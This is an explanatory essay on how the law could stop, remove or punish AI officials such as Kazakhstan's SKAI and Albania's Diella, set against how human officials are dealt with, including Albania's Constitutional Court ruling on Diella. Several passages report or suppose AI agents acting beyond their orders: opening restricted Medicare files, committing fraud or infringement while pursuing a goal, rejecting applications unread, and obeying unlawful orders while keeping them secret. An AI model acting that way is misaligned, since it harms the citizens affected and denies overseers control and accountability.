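# Shutting down or removing an AI official that breaks the law

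## What is an AI official, and what should enforcement against one achieve?

An AI official is software that exercises public power. Public power here means what the law allows a government, an agency or a state-owned body to do to or for other people, such as granting a permit, demanding repayment of a benefit or investing public money. The term covers both a few lines of arithmetic that set somebody's welfare debt and a large language model with a seat on a board.

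When a human official breaks the law, the state can suspend, dismiss, prosecute or sue that person, and the prospect of this keeps other officials within the law. Most of these measures require a living person who holds an office, has something to lose and can be named in a court order. Software fits that description badly, though how badly depends on the kind of software, how it came to act unlawfully and what enforcement is meant to achieve. People seldom spell out that aim, because dismissing or trying a human official tends to serve several purposes at once.

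### Four kinds of AI official

The mildest kind of AI official only advises, and a human signs the decisions. In June 2025 the government of the United Arab Emirates announced, through the Dubai Media Office, that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies from January 2026. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes a more elaborate version that followed in September 2026. This Cabinet AI Advisor consists of 32 specialised advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and recommend a course. The description does not give the software a vote. The same announcement mentions a further system for issuing Cabinet decisions, "supported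 by" AI, but does not specify who signs them. The software is still an adviser if a minister reads each decision and can reject it, but not if the signature becomes a formality, even if the software is still called an adviser.

Other software decides cases automatically, and the outcome takes effect before any human has looked at the individual case. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that inferred welfare debts from averaged income, worked this way. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein reports that autonomous systems at the US federal cybersecurity agency block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year across the government, or about thirty a second. Blocking a connection is very different from ruling on somebody's benefits, but the volume shows why humans sometimes can't approve every decision.

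An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks through a computer with little human direction. Unlike an automatic decision system, which applies a rule to a case, an agent receives a goal and chooses the steps. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, adopts a textbook definition that also includes persisting over time, adapting to change and pursuing goals. The person or body an agent acts for is its principal. Lawyers also use "agent" and "principal" for humans, such as an estate agent and the seller they act for. A public body that gives an AI agent some of its powers is a principal in the same sense.

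The most ambitious example again comes from the Emirates. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* sets out a plan to move half of government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". In May 2026 the Cabinet approved a list of federal services for the first phase, the Dubai Media Office reported. Under the plan, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt agents, which gives the people best placed to slow down a doubtful deployment a reason not to. These are statements of intent and do not show which powers any particular agent holds today.

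Finally, a government can give software a title of office. Albania's AI "minister" Diella is the famous case, but there is more on record about what SKAI, a system on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, has done in its role. The fund presented it in October 2025 as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) says it analyses regulations and the board's own decisions back to 2008. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Euronews, 2025) reports that it can vote on strategic and financial matters. The Prime Minister chairs the board, which decides by simple majority. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, records SKAI at six of seven meetings in 2025.

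The fund's digitalisation director told a briefing in January 2026 that SKAI produces an opinion on each agenda item and votes accordingly. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes him as saying that SKAI had voted in favour on practically everything, like the other members, so there is no sign that it has ever changed the outcome of a vote. It could do so, because the board had seven human members at the end of 2025, and if they split four to three in favour, a vote against from SKAI would leave the motion tied.

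An AI official's seat may itself be unlawful. In January 2026, TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported on a reply from Kazakhstan's financial regulator that an association of minority shareholders had published. The regulator wrote that only a natural person may sit on the board of a joint-stock company, and that this rule is mandatory whoever owns the shares. The reply seems to have changed little, since the software SKAI was apparently still on Samruk-Kazyna's board in May. That month, the stock exchange's notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), announced a new member and put the board at eight people. One human member had left in March, so the eight would be seven humans plus SKAI, unless another seat changed hands in between.

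An AI system's title is a poor guide to its power. SKAI has a title, an avatar in national dress and a vote that has made no visible difference, while a debt-calculating program without any of these can empty a household's bank account.

A trained AI model consists of its model weights, a file of numbers. Loading the file onto a computer and running it creates an instance, or running copy. Many instances can run at once from the same weights, whereas a human official cannot be copied. SKAI runs on a supercomputer that belongs to the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, and it builds on a Kazakh language model that belongs to the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. Its seat is in a third organisation. Removing SKAI from its seat would not delete the weights, and wiping the machine would not stop the ministry from starting another copy elsewhere.

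### How software can break the law

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties and to be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons. Software currently is generally not, so on a strict view it has no duties to breach and cannot break the law. There are two sensible ways to deal with this problem.

One test is whether the act would be unlawful if a human official did it. Kolt calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law because their conduct either complies with the law or violates it, whatever their legal status. Two statutes on the most advanced AI models, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, already use this idea. Both refer to conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The test's weakness is that it doesn't specify the imagined human's state of mind. Opening a citizen's file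 by mistake is legally different from opening it out of malice, and the test leaves open which of the two the software's act should be compared to.

The other way is to ask whether the public body, rather than the software, broke the law, since the body certainly has duties. An agency that takes money from people without a legal basis acts unlawfully, whether a clerk or a program worked out the sum. This approach needs no theory of machine intention and handles automatic decisions well. It works less well when an agent acts outside every task the body gave it, because the body can then deny that the act was its own. It fails when nobody can tell whose agent it was. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) raise this last worry in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, with the example of a government system that hacks a rival politician without revealing where it came from.

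Neither test covers everything, so it seems best to say that an AI official breaks the law when it meets either one. SKAI is a separate matter because the regulator objects to its presence on the board, and nobody has accused it of voting unlawfully.

### A faulty rule, an unlawful order, or an act nobody ordered

Sometimes the software works as designed, but the rule its designers built in is unlawful, as with Robodebt's averaging of income. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The error recurs in every case the rule applies to, which makes it very damaging but also fairly easy to trace once somebody has found it.

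In other cases the software obeys an unlawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues focus mostly on such cases in the US executive branch. They point out that human subordinates have reasons to refuse. The law protects subordinates from reprisals at work if they refuse, a later administration might prosecute them if they comply, and they have their own moral and political commitments. They also leak information, and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light because somebody spoke up. AI systems would by default have none of these incentives, and their makers would engineer them to keep secrets.

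The problem gets worse at scale. Rozenshtein imagines a president who orders a single system to find every visa overstay in the country and generate the enforcement action, which officers then carry out. He thinks current doctrine might well permit that order. The same system would apply an unlawful order just as widely, with no official along the way to object.

In this argument, "by default" means that governments will get obedient AI officials if no rule requires otherwise. A developer could instead build what lawyers call law-following AI, which refuses illegal actions even when its principal orders them. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that obedience may make government more efficient and democratically responsive, and a civil service that ignores lawful instructions is a problem too.

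The remaining possibility is that nobody ordered the act. Kolt describes a company founder who sets several agents to work on market research, a prototype and a pitch to investors, and leaves them unsupervised. One may breach websites' terms of service while collecting data, another may infringe a patent, and a third may write forecasts so optimistic that they amount to fraud. Each agent would be pursuing a goal the founder set, but by unlawful means the founder never asked for.

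In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Because the agent was a company's, no public body misused its powers through it, and the incident is not an example of an AI official breaking the law. But it shows that an agent can get into restricted government records without being instructed to. An agent inside a health department would presumably start with far more access.

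Some real cases will be hard to classify. If a manager gives an agent a lawful order to clear a backlog of applications by Friday, and the agent breaks the law by rejecting them unread, it is debatable who caused the violation.

### Six purposes of enforcement

When an official is human, a state can quickly stop them from acting in office, as events in Kazakhstan in November 2026 show. On 12 November the security service detained Samruk-Kazyna's chief executive, who sat on the same board as SKAI, on suspicion of corruption. On 23 November it detained a member of the management board of the state company Kazatomprom. The next day the company's directors ended his powers and divided his duties among his colleagues, according to *КНБ Казахстана сообщил о задержании членов правления "Казатомпром"* (Report, 2026). By 1 December Samruk-Kazyna had a new head, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed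 Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). Both men were suspects and had not been convicted. They lost the ability to act in office in under three weeks, while any decisions about punishment, money owed and their earlier decisions were left for later. These are among the six separate aims of enforcement.

1. **Stop the conduct.** The unlawful activity ends, at least for the time being. Speed matters most here, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that coordinated AI systems may finish an action before a court can step in.
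2. **Remove the actor.** The official loses the office and the powers that go with it. For software somebody has to specify what must go: the title, the running instance, its access to government systems, or all of them.
3. **Reverse its acts.** A court or the public body cancels the unlawful decisions and, as far as possible, restores the earlier position.
4. **Compensate the victims.** People who lost money, liberty or health receive payment. Software owns nothing, so the money has to come from somebody else.
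5. **Punish and deter.** The wrongdoer suffers a penalty, and others who see it think twice.
6. **Bar the actor from future office.** A dismissed official should not return under another job title. Software can return under another name from the same weights, possibly at several agencies on the same day.

A tool that achieves one of these aims may do nothing for the others. Switching off a debt-calculating program stops new demands but leaves the old ones in force, and compensating the victims does not stop the program. Stopping a system can also do harm. A system that wrongly refuses some benefits may be the only thing paying all the others, and it has no colleagues to take over its duties as Kazatomprom's managers did.

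Which purposes of enforcement matter most depends on why the AI official broke the law. If it followed a faulty rule, the priorities are to stop the violation, reverse its effects and compensate the people harmed, and punishing the program would probably add little. If it followed an unlawful order, the person who gave the order can start another instance after this one is switched off, so enforcement has to deter that person. If nobody ordered the act, a bar on future office matters more than it usually does for humans, because every other instance of the same model may be prone to do the same thing.

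Punishment is the most contestable of the six. If its only purpose is to deter, then reliably correcting the software and pressuring the people who run it might serve just as well. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer will find that answer unsatisfying, but will also have trouble saying what a piece of software could suffer.

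## How is a human official who breaks the law stopped, removed and punished?

Some officials are harder to stop than the two Kazakh executives. How quickly a state can act, and what someone must prove first, depends on the method and who controls it. An employer can suspend a person on suspicion in an afternoon, while a criminal conviction may take years.

### Suspension and dismissal

Suspension takes an official off duty during an investigation. The employer usually orders it, though some countries also let a criminal court do so. It requires reasonable suspicion rather than proof, and it can take effect the same day. The official keeps the post, and often the salary, so a suspension is easy to reverse if the suspicion proves wrong.

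How hard it is to dismiss an official depends on the official's rank. A US federal agency may remove a career employee "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service" (quoted in Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026, *MSPB Strikes Down Tenure Protections for Immigration Judges*). In practice, the agency has to show misconduct or poor work. It normally gives 30 days' written notice, which it can shorten if it has reasonable cause to believe that the employee committed a crime punishable by prison. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member federal body, where the agency must prove that the misconduct more likely than not took place. From January 2017 to March 2022 the board had too few members to decide cases, so some people who contested an initial ruling by one of its judges waited years for an answer.

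### Who may dismiss whom after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress had long protected the members of certain regulatory commissions from dismissal. The five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement, relying on a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*.

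In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that order and overrule the precedent. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to remove subordinates if the public is to hold the president responsible for what they do. The dissenters replied that the Constitution has no provision on this kind of removal and that the founding generation disagreed about it. The only removal process in the Constitution's text is impeachment, as an article in the legal publication Lawfare noted before the ruling.

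The president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court left in place an order keeping Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in her job while she contests her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook respond before firing her. The Congressional Research Service reads it more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection from removal.

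The majority did not decide what happens to ordinary civil servants or to "inferior officers", whose superiors answer to the president. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give the president direct control over almost all federal employees, although other precedents protect them. *Comans*, the first civil service decision to engage with *Slaughter*, has left the main questions open, according to Lawfare.

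*Slaughter* makes it easier to remove an official who breaks the law. But because the president no longer has to give a reason, he can just as easily remove a commissioner who insists on obeying it. The Merit Systems Protection Board judges whether the president's agencies dismissed their staff lawfully, and its members have the same statutory protection that the FTC commissioners lost. If that protection is void too, the president can also dismiss the Board's members without giving a reason.

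### Removal by vote

Legislators can remove an official for serious wrongdoing through impeachment. The US House of Representatives brings the charge by a simple majority. The Senate then holds a trial, and two thirds of the senators present must vote to convict. The charge has to be "treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanors", but each senator decides what that covers and how much proof is enough. In 2010 the Senate convicted Thomas Porteous, a federal judge who had taken money from lawyers, nine months after the House voted to charge him. A conviction removes the official immediately, but by the end of 2024 the Senate had convicted only eight officials, all of them judges.

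Conviction does not by itself bar anyone from future office. The Senate decides that in a separate vote, which needs only a simple majority. It removed another judge, Alcee Hastings, in 1989 over a bribery conspiracy but did not bar him from office. Three years later, voters in Florida elected him to the House of Representatives. Courts can sometimes bar people from office too, for example when sentencing them for federal bribery.

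Parliamentary systems have an easier route, the vote of no confidence, which lets members of parliament bring down a government for any reason. In December 2024, opposition parties in France's National Assembly filed a motion against Prime Minister Michel Barnier over his social security budget, and a majority voted him out two days later. Nobody had to show that he had broken the law. The vote brought down his whole government, so it would have been a clumsy way to remove one corrupt minister. Like impeachment, a no-confidence vote fails when the majority wants to protect the official.

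### Prosecution and contempt

Criminal prosecution can send an official to prison. One federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 242, makes it a crime to use official power to deprive someone of a right under the Constitution or federal law. The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the official acted "willfully". Since *Screws v. United States* (1945), that has meant that the official intended to violate a specific right that the law had already made clear, or recklessly disregarded that right. An official who made an honest mistake isn't guilty. The maximum sentence is one year in the mildest cases and life imprisonment or death if the victim dies.

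Minneapolis fired the police officer Derek Chauvin the day after he killed George Floyd in May 2020. A state jury convicted him of murder eleven months later, and he pleaded guilty to the federal charge under section 242 in December 2021. The case moved fairly quickly, and a bystander's video of the killing made it easier to prove than most.

Some officials also have immunity, which protects the state or an official from lawsuits or prosecution. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using core constitutional powers, and at least a presumption of immunity for their other official acts. A president's subordinates don't share this immunity, but a president can pardon them for federal crimes, though not state ones.

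A judge can punish disobedience of a court order, known as contempt, with a fine or jail. This can work quickly, because the judge can jail someone until they comply. Kim Davis, the elected clerk of a county in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences in 2015 after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage. She had no employer who could dismiss her. A federal judge ordered her to resume, and when she refused he jailed her for five days. Her deputies began issuing licences the morning after she went to jail.

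Contempt of court works less well against an official who can keep defying an order. In December 2011 a federal judge ordered Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff, to stop detaining people only on suspicion of being in the country illegally. His officers continued the detentions. Another judge convicted him of criminal contempt in July 2017, after voters had removed him from office. President Trump pardoned him a month later, before he was sentenced.

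### The suspension of Belinda Balluku

In one Albanian case, a court, the prime minister and parliament each used a different tool and hindered one another. Belinda Balluku was deputy prime minister, infrastructure minister and a member of parliament when SPAK, the country's special anti-corruption prosecutor's office, investigated her over tenders for a road tunnel and Tirana's ring road. She has denied wrongdoing, and no court has found her guilty.

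On 19 November 2025 a special anti-corruption court suspended Balluku from her ministerial duties at SPAK's request. It was the first time an Albanian court had suspended a serving cabinet member, according to Jushi's *The Balluku Case*. The judge relied on Article 242 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which allows public officials to be suspended during an investigation. Prime Minister Edi Rama challenged the suspension in the Constitutional Court, arguing that it breached ministers' immunity and usurped the powers of the bodies that appoint them. On 12 December the Constitutional Court put the suspension on hold, and Balluku went back to work. The vote was five to three, according to BalkanWeb's *Names of the judges who voted against Rama's request for suspension* (2026).

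In its final ruling on 6 February 2026, *Decision no. 8* (2026), the Constitutional Court of Albania rejected Rama's application and lifted the hold. According to the court's summary of the case in its *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026), the judges accepted that ministers have the same immunity as members of parliament. They described it as a limited protection for the office, which does not shield a minister from criminal law. They also found that an exception in Article 242, which protects elected officials from suspension, could not widen the immunity that the Constitution grants.

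The judges then disagreed about whether a court needs parliament's permission to suspend a minister, as it does to arrest one. Some thought it does, because suspension interferes directly with the work of the government, which answers to parliament. The others pointed out that suspension is not among the measures for which the Constitution requires permission. They wanted to read immunity narrowly, and saw suspension as directed at an individual who might obstruct an investigation rather than at the government as an institution.

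The Constitutional Court split four to four, and a decision needed five votes, so it never ruled that a judge may suspend a minister. Balluku's suspension took effect again only because there was no majority to cancel it, and neither group's reasoning is binding in later cases.

Rama and his Socialist Party then announced a change to Article 242 that would stop courts from suspending ministers. A lawyer told Jushi that the change would need 84 votes in the 140-seat parliament, at least one more than the Socialists had. Rama had already refused Balluku's resignation three times, but on 26 February he dropped her in a reshuffle. The court's order had kept her out of office for about six weeks of the 99 days between her first suspension and her dismissal.

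SPAK had asked parliament in December to lift her immunity so that it could arrest her. Parliament refused on 12 March by 82 votes to 47, according to European Western Balkans' *Parliament of Albania blocks the arrest* (2026). Tirana Times' *Parliament Blocks Balluku Arrest and Puts Justice on Trial* (2026) reports that Socialist deputies argued she could no longer tamper with evidence because she had left the government. Her removal from office thus became an argument against detaining her. The argument has some merit, but a former minister may still have influence over the people who used to work for her.

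The investigation continued after the vote. In October SPAK added charges of corruption, money laundering and hiding assets. When it closed the investigation on 28 October, the contracts in question totalled more than €600 million, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Deputy PM Faces Sweeping Corruption Charges* (2026). SPAK did not ask for Balluku's arrest again. Its head, Klodian Braho, said in November that the conditions were the same and that parliament had set limits, according to Koha Jonë's *Kërkesë të re për arrestimin e Ballukut?* (2026). Prosecutors expected to send the case to trial. A year after the first suspension, Balluku had lost her ministry but kept her seat in parliament, and it was still undecided whether she would be punished.

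### Lawsuits, and who pays the damages

Most of these tools do nothing for the victims, who usually have to sue. They don't need a prosecutor's approval, and they only have to show that a violation was more likely than not. Section 1983, a federal law from 1871, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their federal rights.

No equivalent statute covers federal officials. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents who had searched his home without a warrant, and by 1980 it had allowed two more kinds of claim. It then began to refuse new ones. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it told judges not to allow a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide, which there nearly always is. Victims of unlawful force can therefore sue a city police officer personally, but in most situations they cannot sue a federal agent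 who used the same force. They may still have a claim against the federal government.

Even a section 1983 claim fails if the official has qualified immunity, which protects officials unless the right they violated was "clearly established" at the time. To show that it was, claimants usually need an earlier court decision on very similar facts. In 2019 a federal appeals court considered a claim that police in Fresno, California, had stolen more than $200,000 in cash and rare coins during a search. The judges thought officers ought to know that theft is morally wrong, but granted immunity because no earlier decision had clearly established that stealing property seized under a warrant violates the Constitution.

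Qualified immunity does not defeat every claim. Kim Davis could not rely on it because the Supreme Court had settled same-sex couples' right to marry just before she refused to issue marriage licences. In 2023, eight years after her refusal, a jury awarded $100,000 to one of the couples she had turned away.

The Supreme Court justifies qualified immunity partly by arguing that the threat of damages might deter talented people from entering public service, according to SCOTUSblog. Police officers, at least, seem to have little to fear. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, asked 70 of the largest US law enforcement agencies for records of what they had paid in settlements and judgments from 2006 to 2011, then followed up with city attorneys, risk managers and plaintiffs' lawyers, according to the legal review site Jotwell. Her 2014 study covers 44 large agencies and 37 small and medium-sized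 ones.

She found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against officers. Lawyers call it indemnification when an employer pays the damages that a court awards against an official. Officers contributed in 0.41% of cases, according to Reason's *The Fear That Abolishing Qualified Immunity Would Expose Cops*. Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014) reports that officers in New York contributed in 34 cases, paying $114,000 in total, with a median payment of $2,125. The only officer there who paid a whole settlement himself paid $16,500 after his dog attacked someone while he was off duty.

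These figures are old and cover only police, and 26 of the 70 large agencies are missing from the results. But even if the missing agencies were several times stricter, officers' share of the payments would still be tiny.

Schwartz's findings weaken the case for qualified immunity, because they suggest that officers would rarely pay much without it. They also suggest that damages do little to deter individual officers. Cities could make officers pay, but few officers could afford a large award, and the victim would then go uncompensated. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that some cities were refusing to indemnify officers, or threatening to refuse, partly as a bargaining tool. Schwartz told the reporter that plaintiffs would suffer. Indemnification gives up some deterrence to compensate victims. It may also give a city a reason to supervise its police better, though the incentive is probably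 weak if the money comes from taxpayers rather than the police budget.

### What restrains officials before any sanction

Tools this slow and uncertain can hardly be the only reason most officials obey the law. Officials also prevent much lawbreaking earlier, by refusing to carry out unlawful orders.

Fear of prosecution can affect what officials do even if no prosecution follows. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, which is longer than a presidential term, so an official who breaks the law for one president has to think about who will run the Justice Department under the next. Before the CIA first waterboarded a prisoner in 2002, it asked the Justice Department for a written opinion that this would be legal, evidently because it took the risk of prosecution seriously. The department supplied the opinion, and the CIA went ahead. In 2012, under another president,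 the department closed its last investigations into the agency's treatment of detainees without charging anyone.

Federal law also bars agencies from punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require them to violate a law, rule or regulation. As worded, the statute applies only if the order is actually unlawful, so an employee who refuses risks punishment if they are wrong about the law. The standard for whistleblowers is slightly easier to meet, because they need only a reasonable belief that what they disclose is evidence of a violation. In both cases, an employee who suffers reprisals can end up before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which has a history of delays. If courts extend *Slaughter* to ordinary civil servants, the protection could become worth very little, because a president could dismiss someone for refusing and give no reason.

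Whistleblowing matters mainly because it provides evidence for the slower tools, such as prosecution. The Abu Ghraib abuses became a criminal case after Joseph Darby, a soldier at the prison, gave army investigators a disc of photographs in January 2004. Courts martial later convicted eleven soldiers. Without the photographs, prosecutors might have had nobody to charge, or at least no way to prove the charges.

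An official can also resign. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left, and the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening. The refusals did not save Cox, because Nixon needed only one person willing to sign. But they made it obvious that something was wrong, and after a public outcry the administration appointed a new special prosecutor within two weeks. In November a district court ruled that the dismissal had been illegal. Nixon resigned the following August, facing near-certain impeachment.

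## Can a court remove an AI minister?

In October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court ruled on Diella, an AI "minister" for public procurement with an actor's face and voice, which Rama had presented as a member of his cabinet. Opposition deputies wanted the court to cancel Diella's legal basis. Most of the judges held that they had no power to do so, partly because Diella was not a minister. Nobody had doubted that Balluku was a minister when the court considered her suspension.

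### From web assistant to "minister"

Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal where people apply for official documents. AKSHI, the agency that runs the Albanian state's computer systems, built it in cooperation with Microsoft and launched it in January 2025. By September, it had helped issue about 36,600 digital documents, according to official figures.

On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella to an assembly of his Socialist Party as part of the new cabinet. He said that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, and that tenders would become completely free of corruption. A week later parliament watched a video in which the avatar read a script defending its appointment. The argument was that the Constitution refers to institutions that serve the people and does not mention flesh and blood.

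The legal texts gave Diella a much smaller role than the speeches did. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj issued decree 331, which appointed Rama prime minister. Its second article also made him responsible for setting up and running Diella, the "virtual minister of artificial intelligence". Decree 333, which appointed the Council of Ministers three days later, repeated the clause. Neither decree set out any powers for the software.

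The government has nevertheless continued to present Diella as a member of the cabinet. In February 2026 its website showed Diella in the first row of the cabinet list, next to Rama and Balluku, according to Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha*. In August, at an event in Pogradec, Rama publicly asked the avatar what it thought of the education minister, Mirela Kumbaro. The software replied that she was a colleague with valuable experience in public service, according to Dervishi (2026) in *Çfarë mendon Diella për kolegët?*.

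### What Diella has done in procurement

There is little sign that Diella has decided anything about a tender. Rama's statements in September 2025 were about the future, as was his later promise of 83 virtual "children", one for each Socialist deputy. A year later the Constitutional Court described the platform's purpose as processing procurement data faster and more efficiently to prevent unlawful acts. None of the press reports on the judgment names a tender that the software assessed or a contract that it awarded.

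On this evidence, Diella looks like an adviser with a minister's title, and perhaps one that does little advising. Even SKAI has a record of attending and voting at meetings. In the court case, the deputies were therefore challenging a title and a plan, and they could not point to a company that had lost a contract because of the software.

### The challenge by 39 deputies

The deputies came from the main opposition, the Democratic Party. The Constitution lets a fifth of parliament (28 of the 140 deputies) bring certain kinds of case, and more than 28 signed this one. They asked the court to strike out the two clauses about Diella. They argued that the President had created a new kind of ministry, given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in the Constitution or in any law, and bypassed the constitutional rules on appointing ministers.

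The judges examined the case on 26 May 2026 from the documents alone. They announced the result on 8 October, almost thirteen months after the first decree, and published their full reasons on 9 November. According to the October announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the judges considered whether the complaint fell under three of the powers that Article 131 of the Constitution gives them, and found that none applied.

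### Review of legal norms

The court can cancel a "normative" act, one that sets a general rule for an open-ended group of people or situations, if it conflicts with the Constitution. A law that let any prime minister appoint software to the cabinet would be normative. An order for one named prime minister to run one named program is an individual act, like a letter of appointment.

The judges put the Diella clauses in the second group because they address a specific person, the newly appointed prime minister, and affect only his legal position. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) also quotes the judges as finding no "autonomous and sufficient" legal basis in the clauses for creating new powers or state structures.

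The distinction between general and individual acts is ordinary, and the judges' use of it seems reasonable, but it has an awkward effect here. Someone harmed by an individual act would normally challenge it, but this act most directly affects Rama, and Diella was his idea. A government that wants to give software a title is therefore safer from this kind of review if it uses a one-off decree than if it asks parliament for a general law, even though the law would be more democratic.

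### Disputes between state powers

The court also settles disputes over which state body holds a power. The deputies' complaint fitted this description fairly well, since they said the President had intruded on the powers of the prime minister, the Council of Ministers and parliament. The judges accepted that such a dispute can exist even when the bodies involved deny any conflict, because it depends on the nature of the powers and how the act affects them.

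But the deputies lacked standing, meaning they were not entitled to bring the case. An applicant in such a case must be a party to the dispute or a body whose own constitutional powers have suffered directly. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains that the deputies had not identified any power held by one-fifth of the deputies as a group that the decrees infringed.

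The Albanian deputies might have found such a power, for example in their constitutional right to question ministers. They could have argued that questioning a chatbot is worthless. The judges could have answered that Rama is responsible for Diella and that the deputies can question him.

That leaves the bodies whose powers the President was supposed to have usurped. The prime minister and his cabinet had no wish to complain, and the Socialists had a majority in parliament. Rama knew how to use this procedure, because he had relied on it to contest Balluku's suspension (24 ore, *Gjykata Kushtetuese zbardh vendimin për Ballukun*). The court's principle that a dispute can exist without anybody admitting it does not help much, because somebody with standing still has to file the case, and in Albania everybody with standing seems to have been content with the decrees.

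### Review of an office-holder's appointment

The third power looks the most promising for removing a minister. The court can examine whether the holder of a constitutional office is eligible for it, has another role incompatible with it, and was validly appointed. The judges confirmed that this power covers ministers.

The judges then found that Diella is not a constitutional office-holder whose appointment the court could review, whatever words the decrees used. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), a report based on the Albanian news agency ATSH, quotes their reasoning that the virtual minister is an AI program, is not a natural person with legal capacity, cannot act independently, and has no rights of its own. They concluded that the constitutional rules on who is eligible to be a minister therefore do not apply to it.

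The judges also considered whether Diella was a ministry, because the deputies had complained about a new ministerial structure. A ministry has an organisation, its own assets and legal responsibility for what it does, and Diella has none of these.

The opposition had argued that Diella could not be a minister because it was not a person. The court agreed that it was not a person, but concluded that the eligibility rules the opposition wanted to enforce therefore did not apply. If Rama had appointed a human who failed those rules, the judges could have annulled the appointment, but with software there was nothing to annul. Kazakhstan's financial regulator started from much the same premise but concluded that SKAI's seat was unlawful.

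The court's logic is defensible, though it sounds like a trick. Read literally, the Albanian decrees gave Diella no seat in the Council of Ministers. If no appointment took place, a judgment that cancelled it would change nothing. SKAI, by contrast, has an announced seat and a vote on a real board, so there is a position to remove it from.

### The judges who disagreed

Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They thought the court should have decided the substance of the case and struck the clauses down. They said a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility for decisions. They thought calling Diella a minister was more than a political choice or a matter of image, because it conflicts with the law on how the Council of Ministers and the state administration are organised.

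The dissenters treated the label itself as a legal act, whereas the majority considered whether any power had moved. Both approaches have drawbacks. The dissenters would have had the court cancel clauses that, on the majority's reading, only give Rama a task. The majority's approach lets a government use the title of a constitutional office for something that could never lawfully hold that office.

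Another judge agreed with the outcome but thought the majority had decided too much. He thought the case should have ended once the judges had found that the clauses were individual acts. The deputies had not asked for a ruling on disputes between powers or on eligibility, and he did not think a court could enlarge a case in this way. He also warned that *res judicata*, the rule that parties cannot reopen a matter that a court has finally decided, might block future applicants with better arguments on those two points, even though nobody had argued the points properly in this case.

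### What the court did not decide

The majority said there was no room to examine the substance of the deputies' claims. They therefore did not decide whether Diella's position is constitutional, whether a president may give a prime minister this sort of task by decree, or whether any particular use of the software in a tender is lawful.

News organisations drew opposite conclusions from the result. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) reports that Diella's appointment and functioning remain in force. Klan Kosova's *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren “Diella”, por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së* reports in its headline that the court does not recognise the minister. Klan Kosova is closer to the court's reasoning. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) describes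 the practical effect more exactly than either, reporting that the decrees stay in force. Those decrees give a responsibility to Rama.

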